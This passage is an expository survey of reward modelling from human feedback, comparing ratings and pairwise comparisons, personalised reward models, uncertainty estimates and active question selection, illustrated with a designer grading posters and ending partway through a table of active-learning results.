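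Their proof treats each comparison as an exact statement of order. Bradley–Terry models estimate the strength of a preference from how often people choose the winner, but this works only if choices become more consistent as the stakes rise. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would assign about the same gap to both pairs.

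To remedy this, Whitfill and Slocum ask people how much money they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected such prices for more than 25,000 pairs from five people, who reported that naming a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing an answer. A model trained on the prices predicted the prices of new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. This test was fairly easy for the first model because the other never saw a price, but they also found that training on prices improved results on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. The five people never actually paid, so they had little reason to be careful about the amounts.

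The designer doesn't need any of this to choose one poster, since the best one ranks first however large the gaps are. She would need it to train a single generator for many clients, because improving one client's posters could make another's worse.

### When scores and choices conflict

Our assumption so far, that scores and comparisons are noisy measurements of the same utility, can fail. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. For instance, someone may choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, yet demand more money to give up the second bet. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

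Unlike the errors in the formula for scores, such *preference reversals* don't average out. If the designer grades posters mainly on impact but compares them mainly on legibility, more grades and comparisons will make the two rankings more precise, but the rankings will still contradict each other. Reversals are also a reason to be careful with Whitfill and Slocum's prices, although their participants priced the difference between two answers rather than each answer separately, which may reduce the problem.

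Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for a similar conflict in judgements of chatbot answers. Some people rated individual answers from 1 to 7, and others compared the same answers in 500 pairs. Ratings and comparisons gave different verdicts on about 59% of pairs. When the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo did the same tasks, the figure was 58%.

This sounds like a massive reversal, but most of it comes from ties:

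| Ratings and comparisons by people | Share |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% |
| Tie in both formats | 13% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

Two answers can both deserve a 6 even though one is slightly better, so a tie in the ratings doesn't contradict a choice. The ratings and comparisons also came from different people, so differences in taste would produce some of the opposite winners. Still, the ratings and comparisons agree on 41% of pairs, which is poor given that unrelated verdicts would agree on about 33%.

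Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal and not entirely consistent. They write in the abstract that people rated dense answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. In an example they discuss in detail, however, the people comparing liked an answer for its density, and the people rating marked it down for the same reason.

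Testing whether individuals contradict themselves requires the same people to both score and compare answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, did this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and 720 dialogues, each with two possible chatbot answers. The annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, said which of the two they preferred, if either, and by how much.

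A person's scores implied the same preference as their direct comparison in 60% of cases. In another 28%, the person gave a tie in one format only, and in 12% they favoured one answer when scoring and the other when comparing. Some of these contradictions may be true reversals. But people also change their minds when they answer the same question twice, and the study didn't repeat questions in the same format, so we can't tell how many contradictions the change of format caused.

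Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested the common belief that comparisons make better data because people agree on them more. Two annotators gave the same verdict 59% of the time when they compared the answers directly, and 54% of the time when the verdict was inferred from their scores. But direct comparisons also led to more outright contradictions, at 19% against 14%. After correcting for chance, agreement was nearly the same in both formats. But only about a quarter of the dialogues that led to large disagreements in one format did so in the other.

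### Which format trains the better reward model?

Bansal and colleagues then trained separate reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and its comparisons. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot, and had people judge the picks against answers from a stronger chatbot.

When people compared the answers side by side, the small chatbot won 34% of the time unaided, 39% with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers separately, the model trained on ratings raised the score by 5.0 points and the one trained on comparisons by 4.3. So training on comparisons did much better in side-by-side judgments but only about as well in separate ratings. There were also almost twice as many comparisons as ratings in the data. A reward model should be tested in a format that resembles how people will use the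 outputs. The designer will pick her final poster from a shortlist, so side-by-side comparisons seem appropriate.

The 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues was better matched. Regression on ratings scored slightly higher overall than a plain Bradley–Terry model. It led by 84.2 to 80.3 on difficult conversations, but the Bradley–Terry model led by 97.9 to 95.8 on mathematics and coding.

The ratings and comparisons in these data agree far more closely than in the other studies. The correlation between the preference for one answer and the difference in the two helpfulness ratings was 0.90, compared with 0.55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both answers, rated each, and then immediately stated their preference, so they could make the ratings and preference consistent. Another is that each pair's preference was an average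 of the three most similar annotations, which removes much of the noise.

Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating. A five-point scale has too few steps to separate such answers. The designer's ten-point scale has more, but if she gives six posters an 8, the grades won't help her choose among them.

### Graded and tied comparisons

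Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues gave annotators six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. Their Bradley–Terry model improved when they multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference. Requiring a larger gap between the proxy scores when the preference was stronger gave no improvement.

Developers often collect such grades and then throw them away. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the makers of Llama 3 collected four strengths of preference, treated the top two as the same, and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead turn each answer into a number *z* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that A is better, 0.5 is a tie, and 0 means that B is better. The usual Bradley–Terry loss then needs only a small change:

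loss = −*z* log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − *z*) log P(B preferred to A)

For a tie, this loss is smallest when the model gives both candidates the same proxy score, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't learn from the tie.

The method assumes that people's answers are right on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer poster A to poster B. If they can only choose A or B, *z* is 1 in 80% of answers and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.16. If they can also declare a tie, which sets *z* to 0.5, 60% might choose A and 40% might call it a tie. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06, so the same number of answers gives a more precise estimate.

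Liu and colleagues found large gains on RewardBench, whose questions differ from those in the training data:

| Answers allowed | Accuracy, Llama model | Accuracy, Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three, including ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On questions like those in the training data, the differences were less than one percentage point. More importantly, the judgments came from a larger reward model rather than people, and were generated in a way that satisfies the assumption exactly. Real people may use "slightly better" to mean different things, and even its intended meaning is unclear. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that it means 75% of people would prefer the answer, but they use 80% in the experiment, and the plain-language summary of the 2025 conference version of *Reward Modeling with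 Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as an example.

Ties are also less useful when they make up a large share of the pairs. Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and found that making a quarter of them ties raised the Gemma model's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% but hardly changed the Llama model's. With nothing but ties, both models did worse than guessing, because a model can then fit the data perfectly by giving every answer the same score. Still, letting the designer declare a tie has little downside, and it means she doesn't have to invent a preference when she has none.

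### Using both formats

If ratings are good at sorting a large set roughly and comparisons are good at separating similar candidates, it makes sense to use both. Fageot and colleagues provide a way to fit one model to both kinds of answer, called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings). It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary candidate of middling quality. If *u*(A) is the utility of poster A and *t* is that of the imaginary poster, then

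- the chance of preferring A to B depends on *u*(A) − *u*(B), and
- the chance of giving A a thumbs-up depends on *u*(A) − *t*.

The program learns the threshold *t* together with the utilities, which puts both kinds of answer on one scale. A harsh grader has a high threshold. Fageot and colleagues prove that the method has some sensible basic properties, for instance that raising a poster's rating never lowers its estimated utility relative to the threshold.

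In simulations where questions were random and used equal shares of the budget, and all items mattered equally, mixing ratings and comparisons brought no benefit, and comparisons alone were slightly better. Mixing did help when Fageot and colleagues simulated 100 items, a few of them far better than the rest, and measured success by a correlation that gives much more weight to the best items. Their program collected ratings first, then mostly chose well-rated items for the comparisons. In the most striking case, this weighted correlation rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mix. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

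That case had a budget of 100,000 units, and each thumbs-up or thumbs-down used one unit while each comparison used eight. This is enough to rate every item 1,000 times. No designer would give that many ratings, and one who did would remember her earlier answers, whereas the simulated answers were independent. The simulated items also belonged to five known groups, and the answers followed the same formula that the program used to interpret them. Mixing also helped with budgets as small as 500 units, but less.

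Part of the improvement may come from choosing better questions rather than from mixing formats. The program used the ratings to decide which items to compare. Without them, it would have used many comparisons on items far from the top.

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) simulated budgets that a person could manage. Their program searches for the best few of 10 to 160 items, with a budget equal to four ratings per item. Before each question, it estimates which rating or comparison would most reduce the expected loss from selecting the wrong items, relative to the budget the question would use. They assume that a rating is right 75% of the time and a comparison 85%.

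With 40 items, the program used most of the first half of its budget on ratings, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating on the better items. It gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between items close to the cut-off. Goldberger and Rudi measured how much worse the selected items were than the true best ones. This shortfall was between 1.3 and 16 times as large with ratings alone as with both ratings and comparisons.

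How much it helped to add ratings to comparisons depended on how much of the budget each comparison used. When a comparison used as much as two ratings, comparisons alone did about as well as the mix. When it used as much as three, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% with the mix, because the program could switch to ratings. A much simpler plan, which split the budget evenly between ratings and comparisons, was usually worse than the flexible one, by up to 29%, but did about as well in a few settings.

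The case for mixing therefore relies on comparisons taking more effort, whereas Shah and colleagues found the comparison versions of their tasks 27% to 73% quicker. Both can be true, because a thumbs-up takes less thought than estimating the distance between two cities. The effort also depends on what people are judging. Comparing two long reports means reading both, but the designer can take in two posters almost at a glance. For her, a comparison might take no more effort than a careful grade from 1 to 10, but more than a quick yes or no. She could sort many posters into "possible" and "no", then compare the possible ones with each other.

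Both methods assume that ratings and comparisons reflect a single utility. Evidence that the two formats can conflict casts doubt on this assumption. If the designer says yes to posters for their impact but compares them on legibility, the program will fit a blend of the two. The weights will depend on how many questions of each kind she answered, not on how much she cares about each quality.

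## How much can a reward model learn from a few scores?

The designer has graded 40 of the 5,000 posters. If the program learned a separate utility for each poster, it couldn't use her grades to estimate the utilities of the other 4,960.

Estimating a separate utility for each item works well when there are few items and many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, which collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots. Estimating the utilities of N items this way takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. But developers who train reward models usually compare each chatbot answer only once, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged.

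A reward model gets around this by predicting utility from features, which requires some assumptions. One is smoothness, meaning that posters with similar features have similar utilities. A linear model also assumes that each extra unit of a feature adds the same amount of utility for every poster. Most programs also have a *prior*, which favours some models over others before any grades arrive, often those with small weights.

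### Different models can fit the same grades

Suppose all the blue posters among the 40 have large headlines and none of the others do, and the designer grades the blue ones 2 points higher on average. One model could add 2 points for blue and nothing for a large headline. Another could do the reverse, and a third could add 1 point for each. All three fit her grades equally well.

The three models score the rest of the pile differently. If it contains a blue poster with a small headline and a red poster with a large one, the first model scores the blue poster higher, the second scores the red one higher, and the third scores them the same. A prior that penalises the sum of squared weights selects the third model, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². But this choice comes from the prior, and the designer may care only about the headline.

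More grades help only if the newly graded posters separate the two features. When there are more features than grades, the grades cannot determine a unique set of weights. For example, if the program uses 100 features and has 40 grades, there are at least 60 independent ways to change the weights without changing any fitted grade.

The program could also ask her which features she cares about. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people compared mushrooms and said which features mattered to their choice. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, the program inferred that weight was irrelevant, swapped the two mushrooms' weights, and added the result as a new comparison with the same winner. The model needed fewer comparisons than one trained on choices alone, and people did not find the questions much more work. But if people leave out a feature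 that does matter to them, the program adds false data.

### The error in a linear model

The linear case shows how much a reward model can learn from 40 grades when its assumptions are right. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of *d* features, which we standardise to be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. We measure grades relative to the designer's average, and each grade has an independent error with variance σ².

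With *n* grades, least squares estimates each weight with an error variance of about σ²/*n*. To predict a poster's utility, the model multiplies each weight by the poster's value for that feature and adds the results. The errors add up too, so the error variance at poster *x* is about

σ²|*x*|² / *n*

Here |*x*|² is the sum of the poster's squared features, which measures how far the poster is from the average one. It equals *d* for a typical poster, so with 40 grades and 10 features the error variance is 0.25σ². For a poster three times as far from the average, |*x*|² is 90 and the error variance is 2.25σ². If the designer's grades have a standard error of 1 point, the model will typically be off by half a point on the first poster and by 1.5 points on the second.

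The average error is *d*σ²/*n*. Shah and colleagues derived the same formula for scoring posters individually, but here *d* is 10 features instead of 40 posters. Using features reduces the average error variance from σ² to 0.25σ², even for posters she has never seen.

These figures are somewhat too low, because features that are uncorrelated in the whole pile will be correlated by chance among 40 posters. If the features are normally distributed, we should divide by *n* − *d* − 1, which is 29, instead of 40, which gives error variances of 0.34σ² and 3.1σ².

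If the features were normally distributed, a search through 5,000 existing posters could get only about 1.8 times as far from the average as a typical poster. An evolutionary search has no such limit because it makes new posters.

### Average accuracy says little about the best candidates

Even within the pile, the poster with the highest predicted score is unusual. In the direction that most increases the model's score, the top poster of 5,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above average. This makes |*x*|² about 23 and the error variance about 0.56σ², more than twice the average.

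An ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal this. If the designer graded another 40 random posters to check the model, the sample would have only a 33% chance of including any of the best 50. Pairwise accuracy can be even more misleading. A model could rank the best 50 posters in exactly the reverse order, so that the 50th-best came first, and still order 99.99% of all pairs correctly, because only 1,225 of the 12.5 million pairs are within the top 50.

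For this reason, it's better to test a reward model by what it selects. Sun and colleagues did this in more than 12,000 runs across six language models, two datasets, and different amounts and quality of feedback. Each reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and a *gold reward model*, a fixed model that stands in for the human, scored the picks. The gold model had also provided the training comparisons, 5% to 38% of which were made incorrect.

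Their main argument is that a reward model used for selection only needs to put the candidates in the right order, not estimate the probability that one beats another, as the Bradley–Terry model does. They therefore tried a simpler method. They trained a classifier to predict from an answer alone whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's confidence as the proxy score. The classifiers generally selected better answers than the Bradley–Terry models did. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the comparisons were wrong, but people's choices between chatbot answers are rarely that reliable.

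Comparing answers to different prompts also worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt answers were very similar. In the paper's theoretical example, an annotator who is right 67% of the time would be right 78% of the time if the answers' utilities were twice as spread out. So the designer would probably teach the program little by comparing near-identical posters.

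However, "sparse" here means few comparisons per answer, not few overall. The smallest training set had 5,000 comparisons, 125 times the number of grades the designer gave.

### Sparse labels from one person

Robotics researchers have worked with less feedback. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) scored a simulated robot's complete attempts at a task from 0 to 10 and turned the scores into comparisons. Since the program could compare each new attempt with all the earlier ones, a few hundred scores produced tens of thousands of pairs. In simulations, robots needed less feedback to learn this way than with an earlier method that asked for comparisons directly.

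To allow for scoring errors, the program treated a comparison as less certain when the two scores were close. With the paper's settings, a gap of 5 points meant a 99% chance that the higher-scored attempt was better, and a gap of 1 point meant a 94% chance. That 94% seems much too high when a person's scores are off by a point. The main simulations avoided this problem because a script calculated the scores from the true reward.

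In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used real human feedback to train a car in a racing game. They first trained a *world model*, a learned simulator, on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes and labelled moments from these drives as "good" for reaching new road, "unsafe" for touching the grass or kerb, or "neutral". In another version, the person compared pairs of clips.

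The best model trained on labels used 2,205 labels, which took about 61 minutes to give. The best model trained on plain comparisons used 500 comparisons, which took about 59 minutes, and its car drove considerably better. With more than 20 minutes of feedback, comparisons did better than labels for the same amount of the person's time. The 2,205 labels cover only about 45 short clips, and successive moments in a clip look much alike, so the labels are less informative than the same number from unrelated moments would be. The two versions also used different kinds of reward model, so the feedback format may not explain the whole difference.

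The car also provides a real example of the blue posters with large headlines. In training, the road was always grey and the grass always green. The car still drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed either colour, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. That association fitted all the person's answers, so the feedback could not correct the model.

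### Starting from a pretrained model

A reward model needs fewer labels if its features already describe what people care about. Language models learn useful features from text without preference labels, and in *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from these features. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 128 features that were active more often for good answers and 128 that were active more often for bad ones, then trained a small network on these 256 numbers.

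With 1,000 labelled examples, SparseRM was more accurate than four other reward models on a truthfulness test and better than most of them on two safety tests. It has less than 1% as many trainable parameters. Its ratio of features to labels is about the same as the designer's 10 features to 40 grades, although SparseRM isn't linear. But people largely agree about truthfulness and safety, and a pretrained model may have much poorer features for one designer's taste in posters.

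Information about other designers can also serve as a prior. Suppose that we know the average weight designers give each feature, and that individual designers' weights differ from this average by a standard deviation of τ. The best estimate then combines the average with the designer's own grades, and the error variance at a typical poster is about

*d*σ² / (*n* + σ²/τ²)

The prior is therefore worth σ²/τ² extra grades. If σ is 1 and τ is 0.2, it is worth 25 grades, and the error variance is 0.40 before she grades anything, about 0.33 after 5 grades, and 0.15 after 40. When designers differ less, the prior helps more, but personal grades add less. If τ is 1 instead, designers' tastes differ much more, and the prior is worth only one grade.

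### Sharing components between people

Personal reward models try to make individual differences easier to learn by describing them with only a few numbers. The proxy score for person *p* is

*r*ₚ(*x*) = *w*ₚ₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*ₚ₂φ₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₚₖφₖ(*x*)

The functions φ are components that everyone shares, such as a score for formality and another for brevity. The program learns them from many people's answers. For a new person it has to learn only the *k* weights, so *k* replaces *d* in the error formula.

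*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes PReF, a method that needs about 5 to 20 answers from a new person. In a test based on PRISM, its personalised chatbot responses beat the standard ones 76.7% of the time after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10. Responses based instead on instructions people had written about their own preferences won 61.9% of the time. However, language models judged the responses and also provided most of the training preferences, because PRISM contains too few cases in which different people judge the same responses.

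Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, but their preference may partly reflect changes that almost everyone likes. A better test of personalisation would also show people answers tailored to somebody else.

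Bose, Xiong and colleagues (*LoRe*, 2025) tested a similar method with even fewer answers. They reported 71% accuracy for new people in PRISM after about four comparisons each, compared with 61% for a model without personalisation. Lee, Kweon and colleagues could not reproduce this improvement with a different underlying model (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026). Their own method, VRF, represents each person's preferences as a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights.

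| Accuracy for new people | Not personalised | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 93.3% | not tested |
| Simulated users, Lee and colleagues | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | not tested |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | not tested |
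| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason for the discrepancy. LoRe's published code formatted the preferred answers as ordinary text but the rejected ones as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. The test data had the same flaw, so testing on new answers didn't expose it. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. LoRe's developers told them that the bug had affected the published results, so the 71% is not good evidence that four answers are enough.

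Eldagla and colleagues then tested directly whether personal weights help. Their model gives each person the population's average weights plus a personal adjustment. They fitted it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a larger dataset from which they took 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new people, adjusting the weights after five answers lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and adjusting them after even 50 answers did not improve on the average weights.

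The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On simulated people with conflicting tastes, personal weights were right 91% of the time and shared weights 52%. The method also recovered opposing preferences that the researchers had added to PRISM. They acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker or depend on something the features don't capture. They took the features from a reward model trained on general preferences, so the features may not represent individual taste well.

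Lack of data may also explain the result for PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests another personalised reward model, excluded people with fewer than six conversations and still had only about six per person. But this can't explain the result for Community Alignment, where some people gave more than 250 comparisons.

Personalisation is more promising for the designer than these results suggest. Personal models beat the pooled one in *DesignPref*, although each designer had judged 600 pairs. Since she has given only 40 grades, it would be sensible to start from a model of designers in general and use her grades to adjust it slightly. Fitting her weights from five grades alone would probably work less well than using the general model unchanged.

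### Estimating uncertainty

Ideally, the program would estimate how reliable each of its predictions is. In the linear model, the formula σ²|*x*|²/*n* already does this. PReF uses a version for comparisons that weights each answer by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first option. A comparison in which one option has a predicted 95% chance of being preferred therefore counts about a fifth as much as one with even odds.

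A *Gaussian process* applies the same idea without assuming that utility is linear. It assumes that similar posters have correlated utilities, and a function called a *kernel* specifies how strongly. Suppose that utilities vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, grades have an error of 1 point, and the designer has graded a single poster. The uncertainty about another poster's utility falls from 2 points to 1.2 if its correlation with the graded poster's utility is 0.9, but stays at almost 2 if the correlation is 0.1.

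With a fixed kernel, these numbers depend only on which posters she graded, not on the grades she gave. Even if she gave very different grades to two posters that the kernel treats as nearly identical, the reported uncertainty would stay the same. Programs can refit the kernel to the grades, but 40 grades provide little evidence of how smoothly her taste varies from poster to poster.

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately, for instance from different random starting weights or on different subsets of the grades. The three models that Christiano and colleagues trained are an example. The spread of the models' predictions in an ensemble is the uncertainty estimate. This method works with neural networks of any size.

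Both kinds of estimate can be wrong even when their reported uncertainty is low. Suppose that text covers 10% to 30% of each poster the designer has graded, and that her grades rise with the amount of text. A linear model will predict a very high grade for a poster that is 90% text. Another 360 grades in the same range would cut the reported error variance to a tenth, but the prediction would still be absurd. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel would report high uncertainty for that poster, but one that assumed too much smoothness would not.

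Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. If five linear models all have a strong prior for small weights, they will all give 1 point to blue and 1 point to a large headline. They will then predict the same score for the blue poster with the small headline, although the grades don't determine how good it is. Different starting weights and a weaker prior would make the predictions differ, reflecting that uncertainty.

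An uncertainty estimate can't account for a feature that the program doesn't have. If none of the ten features records whether the date is right, a poster with the wrong date gets the same proxy score and the same uncertainty as the corrected version. The estimate also can't reveal consistent errors in the grades, because the program can't distinguish them from preferences. Many searches use uncertainty to choose questions or to penalise risky candidates, so they can miss both problems.

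One way to check the estimates is to measure *calibration*, for example whether the model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Lee and colleagues found that on PRISM, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.4 percentage points for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 2.7 for VRF. In one of their two tests on Reddit summaries, though, the gap was slightly larger for VRF. Calibration is also averaged over ordinary pairs, so a model that does well on this measure can still be far too confident about the few posters it ranks highest.

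## What does choosing the questions interactively gain?

The designer has graded 40 posters and is willing to answer ten more questions. The program could pick the posters for these questions at random, or use its uncertainty estimates to pick the questions whose answers should improve the reward model most.

In the best case, choosing the questions lets the program learn much more from the same number of answers. Suppose the program knows everything about her taste except how much text she will tolerate, and there are 1,024 possible limits. Each time, it can show her a poster from the middle of the remaining range and ask whether it has too much text. If she never makes a mistake, each answer halves the range, and ten answers find the limit exactly. Ten posters picked at random would leave about 170 possible limits on average.

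But people make mistakes. If each answer matches her preference 80% of the time, as the retest of choices between chatbot answers suggested, it carries at most 0.28 bits of information. Ten answers then carry at most 2.8 bits, only enough to identify one of seven equally likely possibilities. No method of choosing questions can exceed this limit, and a poor one can fall far short of it.

### The cycle of question and answer

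An interactive program considers many utility functions the designer might have and gives each a probability. It estimates how useful each possible question would be, asks the best one, updates the probabilities based on the answer, and decides whether to ask another.

Suppose only two versions remain, and they are equally likely. In one she cares mostly about the picture, and in the other mostly about the lettering. The program finds a poster with a striking picture and clumsy lettering, and another with a dull picture and beautiful lettering. She will choose the first poster 90% of the time if she cares mostly about the picture, and 10% of the time if she cares mostly about the lettering.

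She chooses the striking picture. The program multiplies the probability of each version by the probability of her answer under that version, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for pictures and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for lettering. It then rescales the two numbers to add up to 1, so the probability that she cares mostly about pictures rises from 50% to 90%. If she answers a similar question the same way, it rises to almost 99%.

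Real programs keep more than two versions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies the cycle to a robot arm that carries objects past people and laptops. Utility is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop, and the program draws a large sample of plausible weights. It uses the sample to estimate how useful each possible pair of movements would be to ask about, shows the person the most useful pair, and draws a new sample after each answer.

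### How to value a question

Christiano and colleagues scored each pair they could ask about by *disagreement*, which is how much their ensemble's predictions varied. An *entropy* rule instead averages the models' predictions and picks the pair whose average is closest to 50–50.

*Expected information gain* takes the program's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew her preferences:

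information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each version's prediction)

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, measured in bits. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. With two equally likely versions of the designer, four possible questions compare as follows:

| Chance she picks A if she cares about pictures | Chance she picks A if she cares about lettering | Average | Information gain |
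|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

For the question with 90% reliability, the average prediction is 50%, so the program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about her answer. Knowing which version is true would still leave 0.47 bits, because she sometimes answers against her preferences. The gain from asking is the difference, 0.53 bits. With 70% reliability, 0.88 bits would remain, so the gain is only 0.12 bits. When both versions make the same prediction, her answer can't help tell them apart.

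The entropy rule can't distinguish the top three questions, although one of them is useless. Disagreement does better, but if it counts only predicted winners, it treats the 90% and 70% questions as equally good.

The value of a question also falls as the program learns. A similar question is worth 0.21 bits after she has chosen the striking picture once, and 0.03 bits after she has chosen it twice. If the program treats the effort of answering a question as equal to 0.1 bits, it should stop after those two answers.

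Information gain treats everything about her taste as worth knowing, whether or not it affects which poster she gets. A rule based on *expected improvement of the final decision* counts only what might change the choice:

value of a question = expected utility of the best choice after the answer − expected utility of the best choice now

Suppose one poster is worth 9 if she cares about pictures and 5 if she cares about lettering, and another is worth the reverse. Currently, each has an expected value of 7. After the 90% question, the program would pick the poster that matches her answer, with an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, so the question gains 1.6 points. The 70% question gains 0.8 points, half as much, though it gives less than a quarter of the information. If the pile also contains a poster worth 9 in both cases, the program should choose that one whatever she answers, so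 neither question gains anything.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, used this rule to decide what to ask and when. (The formula above follows their description in words, because their printed formula picks the best action separately for each version before averaging, which would make every question worth zero.) The program driving a simulated car on a crowded highway asked the user to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and overtaking, only when the best question was worth more than a set threshold. Twenty-two people tried this program and two others, one that asked at random moments and one that asked when it was very uncertain how good its best action was.

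| | Decision value | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Immediate repeats of the same question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from the user's preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The program that asked when it was uncertain did no better on speed than the one that asked at random, and most of its questions were repeats. A likely reason is that the answers did little to reduce the uncertainty that triggered the questions. People also rated the decision-value program's questions as better timed. The speed figures come from fewer than 22 users, because they include only people who cared more about speed than about staying in a particular lane.

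The decision rule suits the designer best if she wants a single poster, but information gain makes more sense if she wants a reward model for next year's posters too, because it isn't yet clear which decisions will matter.

### The most informative question may be the hardest to answer

Questions about close calls can seem informative because the program can't predict the answer. But the designer may not know the answer either.

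An older rule called *volume removal* has an extreme form of this problem. It multiplies the weight of each version by the probability that version gave to the answer, but doesn't rescale the results. It picks the question guaranteed to remove the most total weight, whichever answer she gives. Suppose the program asks her to compare a poster with an exact copy of itself. Every version predicts 50–50, so either answer removes half the weight, which is the most any question can guarantee. The question is therefore ideal under this rule, even though her answer would leave the versions' relative probabilities unchanged.

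*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper on teaching robots, notes that volume removal can select pairs that look equally good or equally bad to the person. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty in the person's own answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) reported that information gain produced easier questions and faster learning in both simulations and a user study.

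However, the program estimates how hard a question is only from its model of how people answer. If it has a feature for the date and uses the Bradley–Terry model, it will predict a reliable answer when the designer compares a poster that has the wrong date with a corrected copy. If she overlooks the date because it is in small print, the program will treat her guess as strong evidence.

Letting people decline a question helps. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those answers out of the training data. A program could also use these refusals to learn which kinds of pairs to avoid.

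### Chosen questions against random ones

Early tests gave mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. They called this method a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the information they would provide.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports a broader test on 12 simulated robot tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each program started with eight comparisons and then collected 60 more. The answers were simulated, and roughly 5% to 15% were wrong. Zhou and Biyik tried five ways of representing uncertainty in a neural reward model, each with random questions and with questions chosen by information gain. They scored each model throughout learning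 on how much probability it gave to held-out answers.

| How the program represents uncertainty | Change in score from choosing questions | Statistically significant gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | Yes |
| Bell curve around the best fit (Laplace approximation) | +0.04 | Yes |
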